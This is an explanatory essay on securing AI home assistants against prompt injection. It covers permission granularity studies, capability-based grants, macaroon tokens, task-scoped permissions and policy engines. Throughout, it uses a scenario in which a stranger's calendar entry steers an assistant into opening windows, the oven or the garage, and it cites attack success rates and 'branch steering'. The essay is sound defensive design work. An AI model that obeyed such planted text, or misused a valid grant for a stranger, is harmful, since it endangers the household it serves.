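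### Where the comparison with the compiler breaks down

Hardy's compiler strictly separated data from instructions. The name of the billing file was data, and it could affect only where the compiler wrote its debugging notes. No file name could have made the compiler do anything its programmers had not written into it.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, Nora's question and the stranger's calendar entry as one long sequence, and predicts what should come next. The entry therefore has no fixed role as data. Developers can mark it as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the marks are also part of the text the model reads.

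In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares this with SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats it as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible they never will. In his view, an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but a language model is "inherently confusable".

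This weakens the remedies that follow from the Tymshare case. Miller and colleagues suggest that the compiler could use its own key to write bills to the billing file, and a separate key from the customer to write debugging notes. The confusion then can't occur "as long as the compiler uses each key for its intended purpose". A compiler can meet that condition because a programmer decides once which line of code uses which key. A model chooses again with every request, after reading text that may include the stranger's. Separate keys for the calendar and the windows won't protect Nora if the model can use the window key while it is reading an invitation.

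Human deputies have no firm boundary of this kind either. Con artists talk their way past receptionists, and people still give their cleaners house keys, which suggests that households can live with some risk of confusion. But a con artist usually has to work on one receptionist at a time, while a text that fools one copy of an assistant may well fool many others. Nassi and colleagues point out that attacking more users takes little more than sending more invitations.

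The assistant also can't ignore all requests in other people's messages. Paul may text that he has left the oven on, and Nora may tell the assistant to do whatever his message asks. The assistant should then act on his text, just as some people at Tymshare had good reason to send output to the compiler's directory. A list of blocked phrases would be a poor way to tell Paul from a stranger. David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker can rephrase the same request endlessly.

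The comparison with the compiler does hold for the damage, because an attacker who confuses a deputy can do only what the deputy is authorized to do. David C therefore advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to constrain the system's actions with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

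He also likes a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. In Nora's house, the assistant would lose control of the windows and the oven as soon as it read an invitation from a stranger, or even from the dentist. Nora could still ask it to get the house ready, but it would have to do so without looking at her calendar, or leave the oven to her.

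## Should a permission name a device, an action or a situation?

Nora can keep the oven under her own control only if her platform allows separate permissions for the oven and the hall lights, as most platforms do. It is harder to let the assistant turn the oven off but not on, and harder still to let it turn the oven on only while someone is in the kitchen.

A permission can be written at three levels of detail. It can cover a whole device, such as the front door lock. It can cover one of the device's functions, such as locking the door but not unlocking it. Or it can cover a function under certain conditions, such as unlocking the door only while an adult is home. The table shows how each level works for four ordinary tasks in Nora's house.

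| Task | Whole device | One function | Function under conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door at eleven | The assistant can also unlock it | It can only lock, but may lock the guest out | It can lock once the guest is in |
| Let the guest in while Paul works upstairs | It can unlock at any hour | It can unlock at any hour | It can unlock while an adult is home |
| Turn off the oven Paul left on | It can also turn the oven on | It can only turn the oven off | Little to add |
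| Warm the hall before Nora arrives | It can set any temperature | It can set any temperature | It can set 16 to 22 degrees |

A whole-device permission is fine for the hall lights, where the worst command is a nuisance. For the lock, it forces Nora either to let the assistant unlock the door or to lock up herself every night. Giving each function its own permission solves that problem, and almost all of the problem with the oven. It doesn't help with the guest, because the assistant has to unlock the door for them, or with the thermostat, where a sensible setting and a ruinous one use the same function.

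### How SmartThings apps got more than they needed

The best evidence on coarse permissions comes from a 2016 study of ordinary apps, which predates the use of language models to control homes. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash examined the source code of 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home platform, and compared what each app could do with what its code actually used.

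At least 276 of the apps (55%) had requested a group of functions and then used only some of it. SmartThings grouped functions by subject, so locking and unlocking came together, and an app that locked the door at night could also open it. (SmartThings called these groups "capabilities", but they were ordinary permissions, unlike the capabilities Hardy favoured.)

The other, worse cause was that when a user selected a device for an app, SmartThings gave the app every group of functions the device supported, including those the app hadn't requested. This affected 213 apps (43%), some of which may also be among the 276. An app that asked only to read a door lock's battery level could also unlock the door and set its entry codes. The selection screen didn't show this, and even a careful developer couldn't prevent it.

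Fernandes and colleagues showed 22 SmartThings owners a battery-monitoring app, and 20 of them would have let it monitor their door lock. Only three realised that the app could send the door codes to somebody else, and all 22 said they would be upset if it did. These owners were enthusiasts with about 15 apps each, so an average household would probably be no better at spotting the risk.

The 55% figure measures exposure rather than harm. An app counted as having too much access if it could read even one status value it never used, which is much less serious than being able to unlock a door. The true share is probably higher, though, because the researchers counted an app as acceptable whenever they couldn't tell whether it had too much access.

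They also found 68 apps that relied on functions they had never requested. One was meant to wake people by slowly brightening the lights, but it also changed their colour if the lights supported it. The colour change is harmless, but relying on excess access makes that access harder to remove later, because the owner would think the app had broken.

### What SmartThings changed

Fernandes and colleagues reported their findings to SmartThings in December 2015. By April 2016, SmartThings had said its staff were reviewing new and published apps for unsafe behaviour, and that it intended to limit access to what each action needed. Reviewing apps was a reasonable stopgap, but it left the permissions as coarse as before.

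The larger change came when SmartThings replaced its app system and scheduled the old one to shut down on 31 December 2022. According to Samsung's *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022), the new system also processes device commands and automations on the hub in the house, instead of sending them to the cloud as the old one did.

SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* lists the scopes that outside services now request. One scope lets a service read a device, another lets it send commands, and a third lets it rename or delete the device. Each can apply to a single device or to all of them. A battery monitor can therefore read the lock but not open it, which fixes the most alarming case in the study.

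A decade after the study, the app that locks the door at night still gets permission to unlock it. The scope for sending commands covers everything the device can do, and SmartThings lists no scope for locking without unlocking.

SmartThings has also shortened the life of personal tokens, which owners create for their own projects, to 24 hours. Tokens created before 30 December 2024 could last up to 50 years, according to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, so a few may remain valid for decades.

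### What Matter's privilege levels can express

If a home platform can't separate two functions, the device itself might. Every Matter device keeps a list of who may do what, and checks each request against it. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, which documents the shared code that makers can build on, describes four privilege levels:

- View lets a controller read the device's state.
- Operate lets it use the device's main functions.
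- Manage lets it change lasting settings.
- Administer lets it change the access list itself.

Each level includes the ones before it. An entry in the list specifies a level, the controllers it applies to and, optionally, the part of the device or the cluster it covers. A cluster is a set of related functions, such as those of a door lock.

This is enough to let a wall display show whether the door is locked without being able to open it. But locking and unlocking belong to the same cluster, and sending any command requires the Operate level by default. The standard can require a higher level for particular operations, but an entry in the list has no field for a single command, so Nora can't use the list to allow one and block the other.

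An entry also has no field for the time of day, who is at home, or a range of temperatures. It identifies controllers, not people, so if Nora and the guest both use the kitchen speaker, she can't grant Operate to herself without also granting it to the guest.

A list with finer entries might still run out of room, because a device is only required to support three entries per fabric, and the first normally goes to the administrator. Makers can offer more, but an inexpensive lock may have room for only two besides the administrator's.

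Some devices have their own conditions outside this list. Apple's developer documentation for Matter door locks includes week-day and year-day schedules, which can limit when a person's entry code works, so Nora could give the guest a code that stops working on Sunday. According to the Connectivity Standards Alliance, a suggestion to a thermostat under Matter 1.6 has to refer to one of the thermostat's presets, so a controller can't suggest an arbitrary temperature. But a controller with Operate might still send an ordinary command.

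For most devices, the platform has to make the finer distinctions before it sends a command. Google does this for one function by banning the unlocking of doors through Home MCP. Its separate interface for Nest devices groups related functions into traits and checks whether the user has consented to an outside developer reading or writing each trait. Permission for a trait is more specific than permission for a whole device, but a trait can still be too broad. In Google's software for Matter locks, for example, the same trait contains both the lock and unlock commands.

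### Would people use finer permissions?

Finer permissions are worth the effort only if people give different answers for different functions of a device. He, Golla and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* by surveying 425 people in the United States. They first used a study of 31 people to choose 22 functions, from switching lights to deleting a lock's activity log.

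Each participant in the main survey saw one function and said whether each of six people should be able to use it always, sometimes or never. The six were a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Participants also said whether eight circumstances, such as the time of day, should affect the answer.

Answers varied widely between actions on the same device. On average across the six people, 33% of participants would never let someone play music on a voice assistant, but 60% would never let them order goods on it. With a smart lock, 26% would never let others answer the door remotely (excluding the 8-year-old), while 77% would never let them delete the log. A single permission for the whole speaker or lock would be wrong for many participants, whichever way they set it.

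Who was asking mattered even more. Averaged over all the functions, about 94% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18% for a visiting relative, 10% for a babysitter, 8% for the 8-year-old and less than 1% for a neighbour. But participants were more wary of letting the relative watch live video. 57% would never allow it, against 33% for the babysitter, who can use the camera to help look after a child. A single score for how much Nora trusts someone wouldn't capture this difference.

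Circumstances mattered too. The user's age affected the decision for 78% of participants on average, often as a stand-in for whether the person could use the device responsibly. The current state of the device mattered to only 24%. For live video, 81% cared where the camera was, since viewing a driveway is very different from viewing a bedroom. About two-thirds cared about the time of day for playing music and running a robotic lawn mower.

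About 44% said it mattered who else was nearby, but they disagreed about how. Some would allow more when they were there to supervise, while others would allow less because the other person could ask them instead. A platform therefore shouldn't assume a rule such as "only while an adult is home", which suits some families but would be odd for others.

The 425 participants were spread over 22 functions, or about 19 per function, so one person could change a figure by about five percentage points. The large differences are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Most of the situations were hypothetical, and the list did not include an oven or a heater.

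More importantly for Nora, the survey asked about people, and an AI assistant doesn't fit any of the six relationships. It acts for Nora, whom Paul would presumably trust with everything, but it also reads messages from people neither of them would let into the house.

### How many choices can a household make?

Setting a separate permission for each of 22 functions and six kinds of people means making 132 choices, before anyone adds a condition. Hardly any family would work through them all, and a tired parent who tried would probably start approving everything after about thirty.

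The main objection to fine-grained permissions is that more detailed questions are unlikely to help if people don't read the simple ones. Experience with phones supports this. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study of Android in which only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% could answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

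Tyche is an attempt to get some of the benefit without the extra questions. It sorts each device's functions into low, medium and high risk, and an app requests access to a device at one of these levels. An app that locks the door at night requests medium-risk access to the lock. It can then lock the door but not unlock it, because unlocking is high risk. Granting high-risk access also grants medium- and low-risk access. The user still makes one decision per device, but the risk level gives them some idea of what could go wrong.

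To build the groups, Rahmati and colleagues had three security experts rate 146 SmartThings functions, covering 61 types of device, on a scale from "not concerned" to "would not allow". A clustering program divided the average ratings into three groups. The researchers also recruited 400 people online to rate the same functions, and kept 210 responses after removing careless ones. Some participants saw only a description of each function, while others also saw an example of misuse, such as someone leaving a space heater on until it starts a fire.

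Both groups ranked the functions in roughly the same order as the experts. The correlation was 0.6 for people who saw only the description and 0.75 for those who also saw the example, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the first group rated 82 of the 146 functions as high-risk and the second rated 69, while the experts rated only 26. The experts' shorter list seems the better default, because if a platform followed its users' ratings, about half of all functions would carry the most serious warning and people would soon ignore it.

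Rahmati and colleagues converted three apps to Tyche and report that the apps lost 60% of their access to high-risk functions and still worked. Their lists of functions suggest that 60% means three functions out of five. The apps lost the ability to unlock a door, to see whether it was locked, and to silence a smoke siren. These were well worth removing, but three apps can't show how much excess access Tyche would remove across a whole app store.

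Risk groups separate dangerous functions from mild ones, but the two functions that remained show that they can't separate one dangerous function from another, even when an app needs only one of them. An energy-saving app needed to turn devices off when the house used too much power, and it kept the ability to turn them on as well. Both functions were in the high-risk group because turning on an outlet could start a heater, and turning one off could stop a refrigerator or medical equipment.

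A platform could avoid this by keeping its rules at the level of functions and using risk groups only to decide what to ask the user. The energy saver would get only the "off" function, and Nora would see a single question with a high-risk warning. Because the software can check more rules than it asks a person about, the burden on users is a good reason to avoid long permission screens but a weak reason to give an app the whole device.

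Good defaults can remove more questions. He and colleagues derive several from their survey, such as letting anyone at home adjust the lights, letting nobody delete the log, and requiring supervision for young children. They suggest that a platform start with such defaults and adjust them with a questionnaire during set-up.

Some of the defaults would need exceptions immediately. One bars visitors from ever using the functions of locks, doors or cameras. Yet 67% of the participants asked about answering the door would sometimes let a babysitter do it, and 78% would sometimes let a visiting relative. The rule would block Nora's guest when the first parcel arrived. Neither study tested whether people make better decisions when shown risk groups or these defaults, so the saving in effort is plausible but unmeasured.

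### One heater, two levels of risk

Tyche gives each function a fixed risk rating, but the real risk can change with the user, as Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge, and it can also change within an hour.

Suppose the guest room has a portable heater on a switchable outlet. At nine in the evening, a guest is reading beside it, and turning it on helps them. At ten the next morning, everyone is out and a towel has slipped onto the heater. The same command to the same outlet could now start a fire with nobody there to notice. Turning the heater off is usually the safe choice, except in a hard frost.

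Nora needs a condition for this outlet, such as allowing the heater on only while somebody is home, because no single rating fits it. Rating the outlet "high risk" would stop the assistant from warming the room for the guest, and rating it "low risk" would let the assistant heat an empty house.

If the platform checks that condition only when the command arrives, the guest can go out ten minutes later and leave the heater running, so the rule also has to turn the heater off when the last person leaves or after a fixed time. The front door has the same problem. The assistant can rightly unlock it while Paul is home, but the door doesn't lock itself when he goes to the shop.

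The platform also has to know who is home. A phone's location is a common clue, but Paul sometimes leaves his phone on the charger when he goes out. In *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, Montenegro, Son and colleagues describe Matter 1.6's provisional design for sensors that can tell an adult from a child and detect activities such as sleeping or falling. These sensors would make "while an adult is home" much easier to check. They would also produce a detailed record of when the house is empty, so it would be unwise to let the assistant read the whole record just because one permission depends on the sensors.

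Somebody could also falsify the information. On the old SmartThings system, Fernandes and colleagues showed that an app with no relevant permissions could get the platform to accept a false report that the home was no longer in vacation mode. Another app, which switched lights on and off to make the empty house look occupied, then stopped. SmartThings now lists a separate scope for changing a home's mode.

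Nora's assistant already has a version of this problem because it can set her status to "home". If the rule for unlocking the door depends on that status, the assistant can meet the condition itself, and a stranger can get it to do so with a misleading message. An assistant shouldn't be able to change the facts that its permissions depend on. Nora could have the platform check whether she is home using a sensor the assistant can't write to, or she could remove the assistant's permission to change her status.

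All this makes conditions hard to get right, so they are best kept for the few functions that could injure someone or let someone in. Most houses would need them only for unlocking the door, opening the garage, turning on the oven or the heater, and starting the car, and not for functions like the lights.

Each condition also needs a rule for what the platform does when it can't tell whether the condition is met. If the sensor in the hall has a flat battery, the platform should refuse to start the guest's heater, because a cold room is better than a fire. But it shouldn't turn off the boiler just because the battery is flat. A wrong refusal at the front door can be serious too. Among the people in He and colleagues' survey who would always let someone check whether the door was locked, 64% of the answers called a mistaken refusal of even this check a major inconvenience.

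## Can authority be granted for one task at a time?

Nora's request to get the house ready is finished by a quarter past six, when she drives in. The permissions behind it may last for years, however carefully somebody has written their conditions. For most of that time Nora has no use for them, but a stranger who misleads the assistant can still exploit them. A platform could instead give the assistant only the permissions one task needs and take them back afterwards. Computer scientists have worked on this approach, called capability-based security, since the 1960s.

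### A list or a reference

Home platforms mostly protect a garage door with some kind of list of who may open it, such as Nora, Paul and the assistant. When a command arrives, the platform looks up the sender in the list. The command itself only has to name the door.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. If the garage door worked this way, Nora's phone would hold a reference to the door and open it with that reference. A program without such a reference could not open the door, even if it had the door's name and location.

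Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how they change over time, which a table of permissions for a single moment can't show. Many people have taken the two designs to be equivalent because both can be read from such a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in each cell. A list of who may use the garage door is one column, and the capabilities that one program holds are one row. Somebody has to keep the names on a list up to date, so in practice lists name people or accounts, which seldom change. A capability system can create and discard programs all the time, each with its own set of rights.

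This difference makes it possible to grant authority for one task. A list can easily name "the assistant", but it can't easily name "the assistant while it gets the house ready this afternoon". With capabilities, the platform could start a separate run of the assistant for that job and give it only the references the job needs.

According to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966. They were designing an operating system for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each program had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a section of memory, and specified how the program could use it, such as reading but not writing. To use a capability, the program gave the operating system that capability's position in the list.

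A program could also start a subordinate program, which began with an empty capability list. The parent could copy some of its own capabilities into that list, with fewer rights if necessary, and remove them later. This was useful for debugging because it kept an untested procedure from accidentally destroying its owner's files, and an assistant that reads strangers' messages warrants similar caution.

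MIT built a version for a small computer with five typewriters, and students used it until the mid-1970s. A group at the University of Chicago began a more ambitious machine in 1967 but never finished it. Its design kept capabilities in separate registers and memory areas where programs could not write ordinary data, so no program could make up a capability for itself.

### Saving the billing file

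At Tymshare, a customer destroyed the billing records by giving the compiler the name of the billing file. Hardy explains how capabilities would have prevented this:

1. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and no general right to write in that directory.
2. A customer who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive them, instead of a file name.
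3. The compiler uses Tymshare's capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the notes.
4. A customer who has learned the name of the billing file has no capability for it, and therefore nothing to give the compiler.

Nobody has to maintain a list of sensitive files, and someone with legitimate access to the directory can still have notes sent there by supplying a capability for a file in it.

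This works because the compiler never holds a capability for the billing file. A badly written compiler could still put debugging notes in the statistics file, but it couldn't overwrite the bills. Nobody can rely on a language model to use each capability only for its purpose, as they can with a compiler, so it is much safer to withhold the dangerous ones.

### Two grants for one drive home

Suppose the platform replaces the assistant's access to the whole house with two grants for this afternoon. One lets it set the hall thermostat to 20 degrees, until 19:00. The other lets it open the garage door once, when the car arrives. The assistant then reads Nora's calendar, where a stranger has hidden instructions in an entry. The table covers the worst case, in which the assistant tries to follow every instruction.

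| What the entry asks for | With access to the whole house | With the two grants |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window or turn on the oven | Works | Fails, because no grant covers either |
| Open the garage now | Works | Fails, because the car is still at the office |
| Open the garage when the car arrives | Works | Works once, as Nora wanted |
| Turn the heating off | Works | Fails, because the only permitted setting is 20 degrees |
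| Start heating too early | Works | Works, and wastes some gas |
| Leave the hall cold | Works | Works, because the assistant doesn't have to use a grant |

The grants also prevent indirect access to the garage. The assistant can't mark Nora as home to trigger Paul's routine, and it can't text Paul asking him to let in a plumber. Someone still has to check what else the permitted actions can cause. If Paul has another routine that opens a skylight when the hall gets warm, the thermostat grant also gives the assistant some authority over the skylight.

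Writing even two grants takes some care. The condition "when the car arrives" should depend on the location the car reports, because the assistant might be able to change Nora's status. The garage grant also needs an expiry time in case Nora goes out to dinner instead. It covers opening the door but not closing it, so the door stays open until she closes it herself. When the heating grant expires at 19:00, the assistant can no longer change the thermostat, which stays at 20 degrees unless the platform also turns it down.

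None of this helps if the assistant also keeps its old access. With a token for the whole house, it can still open the window. Hardy wrote that some systems that added capabilities to traditional access rules suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages.

### Passing on less and taking it back

If the orchestrator leaves the heating to a sub-agent, it can give the sub-agent the thermostat grant with an earlier expiry time, such as 18:30, and keep the garage grant. Passing on a weaker version of a grant is called attenuation.

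Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, give an exact rule for their authorization system for AI agents. Suppose a grant covers action a on resource r, allows b uses until time e, and has d further handovers left. The version that an agent passes on has to satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Each handover reduces the number remaining, so the chain has to end. The rule is a little rigid because the action and resource have to stay the same. An agent with a grant for all the lights could pass it on for a shorter time, but not for the hall light alone.

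Nora can take a grant back, even though the platform has no list from which she could delete the assistant's name. For years, researchers cited the lack of such a list as a flaw of capabilities, but Miller and colleagues describe a solution that dates from 1974. The assistant gets a reference to a small forwarding program, which passes the assistant's commands on to the garage door. Nora keeps the control that stops the forwarding. If she uses it, the assistant's reference stops working, and so does every copy that the assistant has passed on, so nobody has to track the copies down.

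AgentCap can also revoke grants automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 by default. Every refused request or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.274. At that point the system revokes all the agent's grants and isolates it. A normal result adds only 1% of the distance between the current score and 1, so an agent needs 79 normal results to get back to 0.8 after a single refusal. The system's example policy for a bank requires a score of 0.8 for sending money. A household might accept such a rule for the garage door, but an assistant shouldn't lose control of the heating in winter because it got three requests wrong.

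In all these designs, revocation affects only later commands. If the garage is already open, somebody still has to close it.

### Restrictions that the holder can't remove

An operating system can keep capabilities where programs on the same computer can't alter them. But the assistant, the home platform and the carmaker's server run on different computers, so a grant has to travel between them as data, and its holder could try to edit it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) prevents this with a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a text into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but it isn't feasible to produce the right string without the key or to work out the key from the string.

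A macaroon is a token with a chain of these strings behind it. The platform keeps a secret key k, gives the grant an identifier id, and calculates:

s(0) = HMAC(k, id)

s(i+1) = HMAC(s(i), restriction i)

Each string serves as the key for the next one. Nora's heating grant would need three restrictions:

- s(1) = HMAC(s(0), "device: hall thermostat")
- s(2) = HMAC(s(1), "action: set to 20 degrees")
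- s(3) = HMAC(s(2), "time: before 19:00")

The assistant receives the identifier, the restrictions in readable text, and s(3), but not k or the earlier strings. When it sends a command, the platform repeats the calculation from k and compares the result with s(3). If they match, nobody has tampered with the restrictions, and the platform checks whether the command meets all of them.

The assistant can restrict the grant further without contacting the platform. It adds "time: before 18:30", computes s(4) using s(3) as the key, and gives s(4) to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can't remove the new restriction, because that would require s(3), which it can't work out from s(4). If it changes "18:30" to "23:00", the platform's calculation will no longer match s(4). Adding "time: before 23:00" as a further restriction wouldn't extend the deadline, because every restriction has to hold.

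The home platform can't check the condition "when the car arrives" itself, because it doesn't know where the car is. A macaroon can require confirmation from another service, in this case the carmaker. To set this up, the platform creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it into the restriction. The platform can decrypt one copy, and the carmaker can decrypt the other, which comes with the statement to check, "the car is at home".

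When Nora pulls in, the assistant sends the carmaker its encrypted copy of the key. The carmaker checks the car's location and uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a minute. The assistant presents both macaroons, and the garage opens. The assistant can't fake the arrival, because it can't decrypt either copy of the key. The carmaker doesn't need to know that its answer will open a garage.

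The chain can't limit a macaroon to one use, because a used macaroon looks the same as a new one. The platform therefore has to record each use. Only a service that knows k can check a macaroon. Anyone who copies one can use it within its restrictions, which is a good reason to make it expire quickly. Birgisson and colleagues point out that macaroons take so little computation to make that they can expire after a few seconds.

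Copying is a particular concern with language models. A macaroon is a piece of text, so if it is in the model's context, a stranger might get the model to put it in an email. To avoid this, ordinary software could hold the macaroons and let the model refer to them by number, just as programs in the 1966 design referred to positions in their lists.

### Leases in a small test home

In *HearthNet*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a home system in which AI agents need a new grant for every change they make. A root agent receives requests and divides them among manager agents, which have no lasting right to operate anything. The root agent must issue a manager an "actuation lease" before that manager can change a device.

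The lease identifies the manager, the device or type of device, the permitted operation and the range of values. It also has an expiry time, a readable reason for the records, and the versions of the home's recorded state and policy that the root agent used to make its decision. The software that operates each device refuses a command if the lease is missing, expired or out of date, or if it doesn't cover the command. A lease can therefore become invalid before it expires, for instance because somebody has changed the lights in the meantime.

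The test home had four agents and about ten devices, including lights, speakers, a camera and a television. The system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, with no false rejections. Checking a lease nearly always took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. Five trials of each kind are very few, but the check only compares a handful of values, so frequent errors would be surprising.

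The researchers gave the system the request "I'm working from home today." The agents gave the lights a "club-style tone" at less than 60% brightness, turned the speaker down to below 30% and switched off the television. When an evening routine then tried to dim the lights further, the root agent refused, in order to protect what the paper calls "the bright lighting that the user explicitly requested". The user had not mentioned the lights, so the leases, though valid, protected a setting that the agents had guessed.

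### Who chooses the grants?

Someone or something has to turn "get the house ready" into two exact grants. If a language model does this, a stranger who manipulates the model can make it issue a grant for the window, and that grant will pass every later check.

HearthNet has this weakness because its root agent is a language model. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, recommends letting models propose actions and using fixed checks or leases to confine them, but in HearthNet a model also issues the leases. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but are otherwise honest, and their design does not cover manipulated agents.

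One reply is to choose the grants before the assistant reads anything a stranger could have written. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) does this for office software. Macaroons provide no way to determine which rights a request needs, the paper notes, so a small model compares the user's request with descriptions of all the available rights and selects a limited number of the closest matches. The system puts these into a macaroon before any agent starts work, and the agents can only narrow them. With over 3,100 functions to choose from, the selection included every right the request needed in more than 90% of cases. It could also include unnecessary rights, but 99.5% fewer than if the agents had received all the user's rights.

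Those requests were fairly specific, such as a question about the salary of a project's leader. A broader request such as "Get the house ready" is only slightly similar to each device in the house.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested how accurately models chose permissions for 100 workplace tasks, with 15 possible permissions. A small model trained for the purpose granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. If household requests were equally hard and a family made ten a day, the small model would grant unnecessary permissions for about two of them and withhold necessary permissions for about two.

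Before the tests, Noyan had set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met it at any of six settings, though Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025 and a current model would probably do better. Even so, choosing permissions by task removed much more risk than choosing them by job. Limits based on a person's department eliminated 28% of the exposure, weighted by severity, and adding the small model raised this to 84%. The 84% somewhat overstates the benefit because it includes the removal of permissions that the tasks needed.

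Noyan acknowledges that the model will also grant too much if an attacker has influenced the description of the task. Nora's spoken request is safe in that respect, but it doesn't contain everything the assistant needs. Whether to preheat the oven depends on the dinner listed in the calendar. If the platform fixes the grants before the assistant opens the calendar, it has to include the oven every day or never. If the assistant can request more grants after reading the calendar, an entry written by a stranger can influence the request.

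Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, try to get around this by letting a model propose grants after it has read everything, then having ordinary software check where each part of a proposal came from. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and report the results in a particular code repository. The PDFs may supply the report's contents, but only the user may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names another repository, the software finds no matching words in the user's request and rejects the proposal. The check would also catch an agent's mistakes, such as taking a table heading for the repository's name.

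The software accepted none of the unsafe actions among 3,746 security-related events replayed from existing tests. When Zheng and colleagues made it treat all sources as equally trustworthy, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested it against attackers who adapt to how it labels sources and generates grants.

This would defend Nora well against the calendar entry. The entry could influence when the hall gets warm, but it couldn't add the window, because she never mentioned it. However, she never mentioned the thermostat or the garage either, so a strict check would also refuse what she wanted.

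Nora could solve this by deciding in advance what "ready" may include, such as the hall lights, the thermostat at up to 20 degrees and one opening of the garage when the car arrives. The model would then choose from that set each afternoon, and a manipulated model could not go beyond it. This seems the most practical answer for requests that come up every week. But the set has to be right, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say their system can't make up for a policy that allows too much or trusts the wrong source. The set also won't cover new requests, such as the first time Nora asks the assistant to get the house ready for her mother's visit.

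For new requests, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends turning plain language into rules that a person can review. Nora could check a rule such as "heat the hall to 20 degrees until 19:00" much more easily than a model's reasoning. But if her request was ambiguous, the rules will show only one interpretation. The paper lists detecting such ambiguity as a problem for further research.

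### A valid grant for the wrong task

Suppose Nora has also asked the assistant to let a courier leave a parcel in the garage. The platform adds a grant that lets the assistant open the garage door once between 16:00 and 18:00. At 16:10, the assistant reads a calendar entry in which a stranger has written that the courier is outside. The assistant uses the courier's grant, and the door opens for the stranger. The platform allows this because the request is for the right door, at a permitted time, under an unused grant.

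Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries all its keys until one fits can be confused even if each key is legitimate, so they suggest labeling each key with its purpose. AgentCap similarly requires an agent to declare an intent with each request, and the grant it receives is valid only for that intent. But the model supplies the declaration, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note, so a manipulated model can falsely declare that it is opening the door for the courier.

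AgentCap also checks where sensitive details came from. If an agent tries to make a payment and the recipient's name appears only in an untrusted document, the system refuses. This is a strong check for payments but less useful for a garage door, because the command to open it contains no recipient to trace and is the same whether a courier or a burglar is outside.

Separate runs of the assistant help more. AgentCap ties each grant to one session, and an agent in an unrelated session can't use it. If the platform handles the parcel in one session and the drive home in another, a calendar entry that the assistant reads while getting the house ready can't affect the courier's grant. However, the assistant then can't easily combine the two jobs, for instance by noticing that Nora will be home before the courier comes.

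Separate sessions don't help if a stranger sends a false delivery message and the assistant reads it in the parcel session. The grant, the session and the declared purpose are all correct, but the person at the door isn't the courier. The platform would need evidence that doesn't pass through the assistant, such as a delivery code that the courier types into a keypad beside the garage.

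## How well do limits enforced outside the model work?

Designers let the model propose an action but leave the final decision to a policy engine outside the model. They want this check to resist persuasion the way a garage keypad does. The keypad compares the digits a courier types with a stored code, so a stranger might guess the code but can't persuade the keypad to accept a different one.

A valid token doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorized, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes, so it can't keep an assistant within its authority. Training can't either, because it only makes manipulation succeed less often. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), 1.5% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded when it had no outside defence. If that rate held in ordinary homes, a stranger who sent malicious invitations to a thousand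 households would succeed in about 15. Filters that screen incoming text also help, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many protect much less well against attacks that adapt to the defence than against a fixed set.

A policy engine receives a request such as "open, garage door" and some facts about the situation, so it doesn't have to interpret the invitation. It always gives the same answer to the same request and facts, but whether that answer is good depends on the rules.

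### Fixing the plan before reading the calendar

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program containing every step the task may need, and never sees the emails or calendar entries that the tools return.
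2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check rules about those sources.

For Nora's request, the plan might be to set the hall to 20 degrees, check the calendar to see whether the family is eating at home, and preheat the oven if so. A calendar entry with an instruction to open a window has no effect, because no step in the plan opens one. But a stranger could still get the oven turned on with a false entry about dinner. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, meaning that outside text can affect which steps in the plan are carried out but can't add any.

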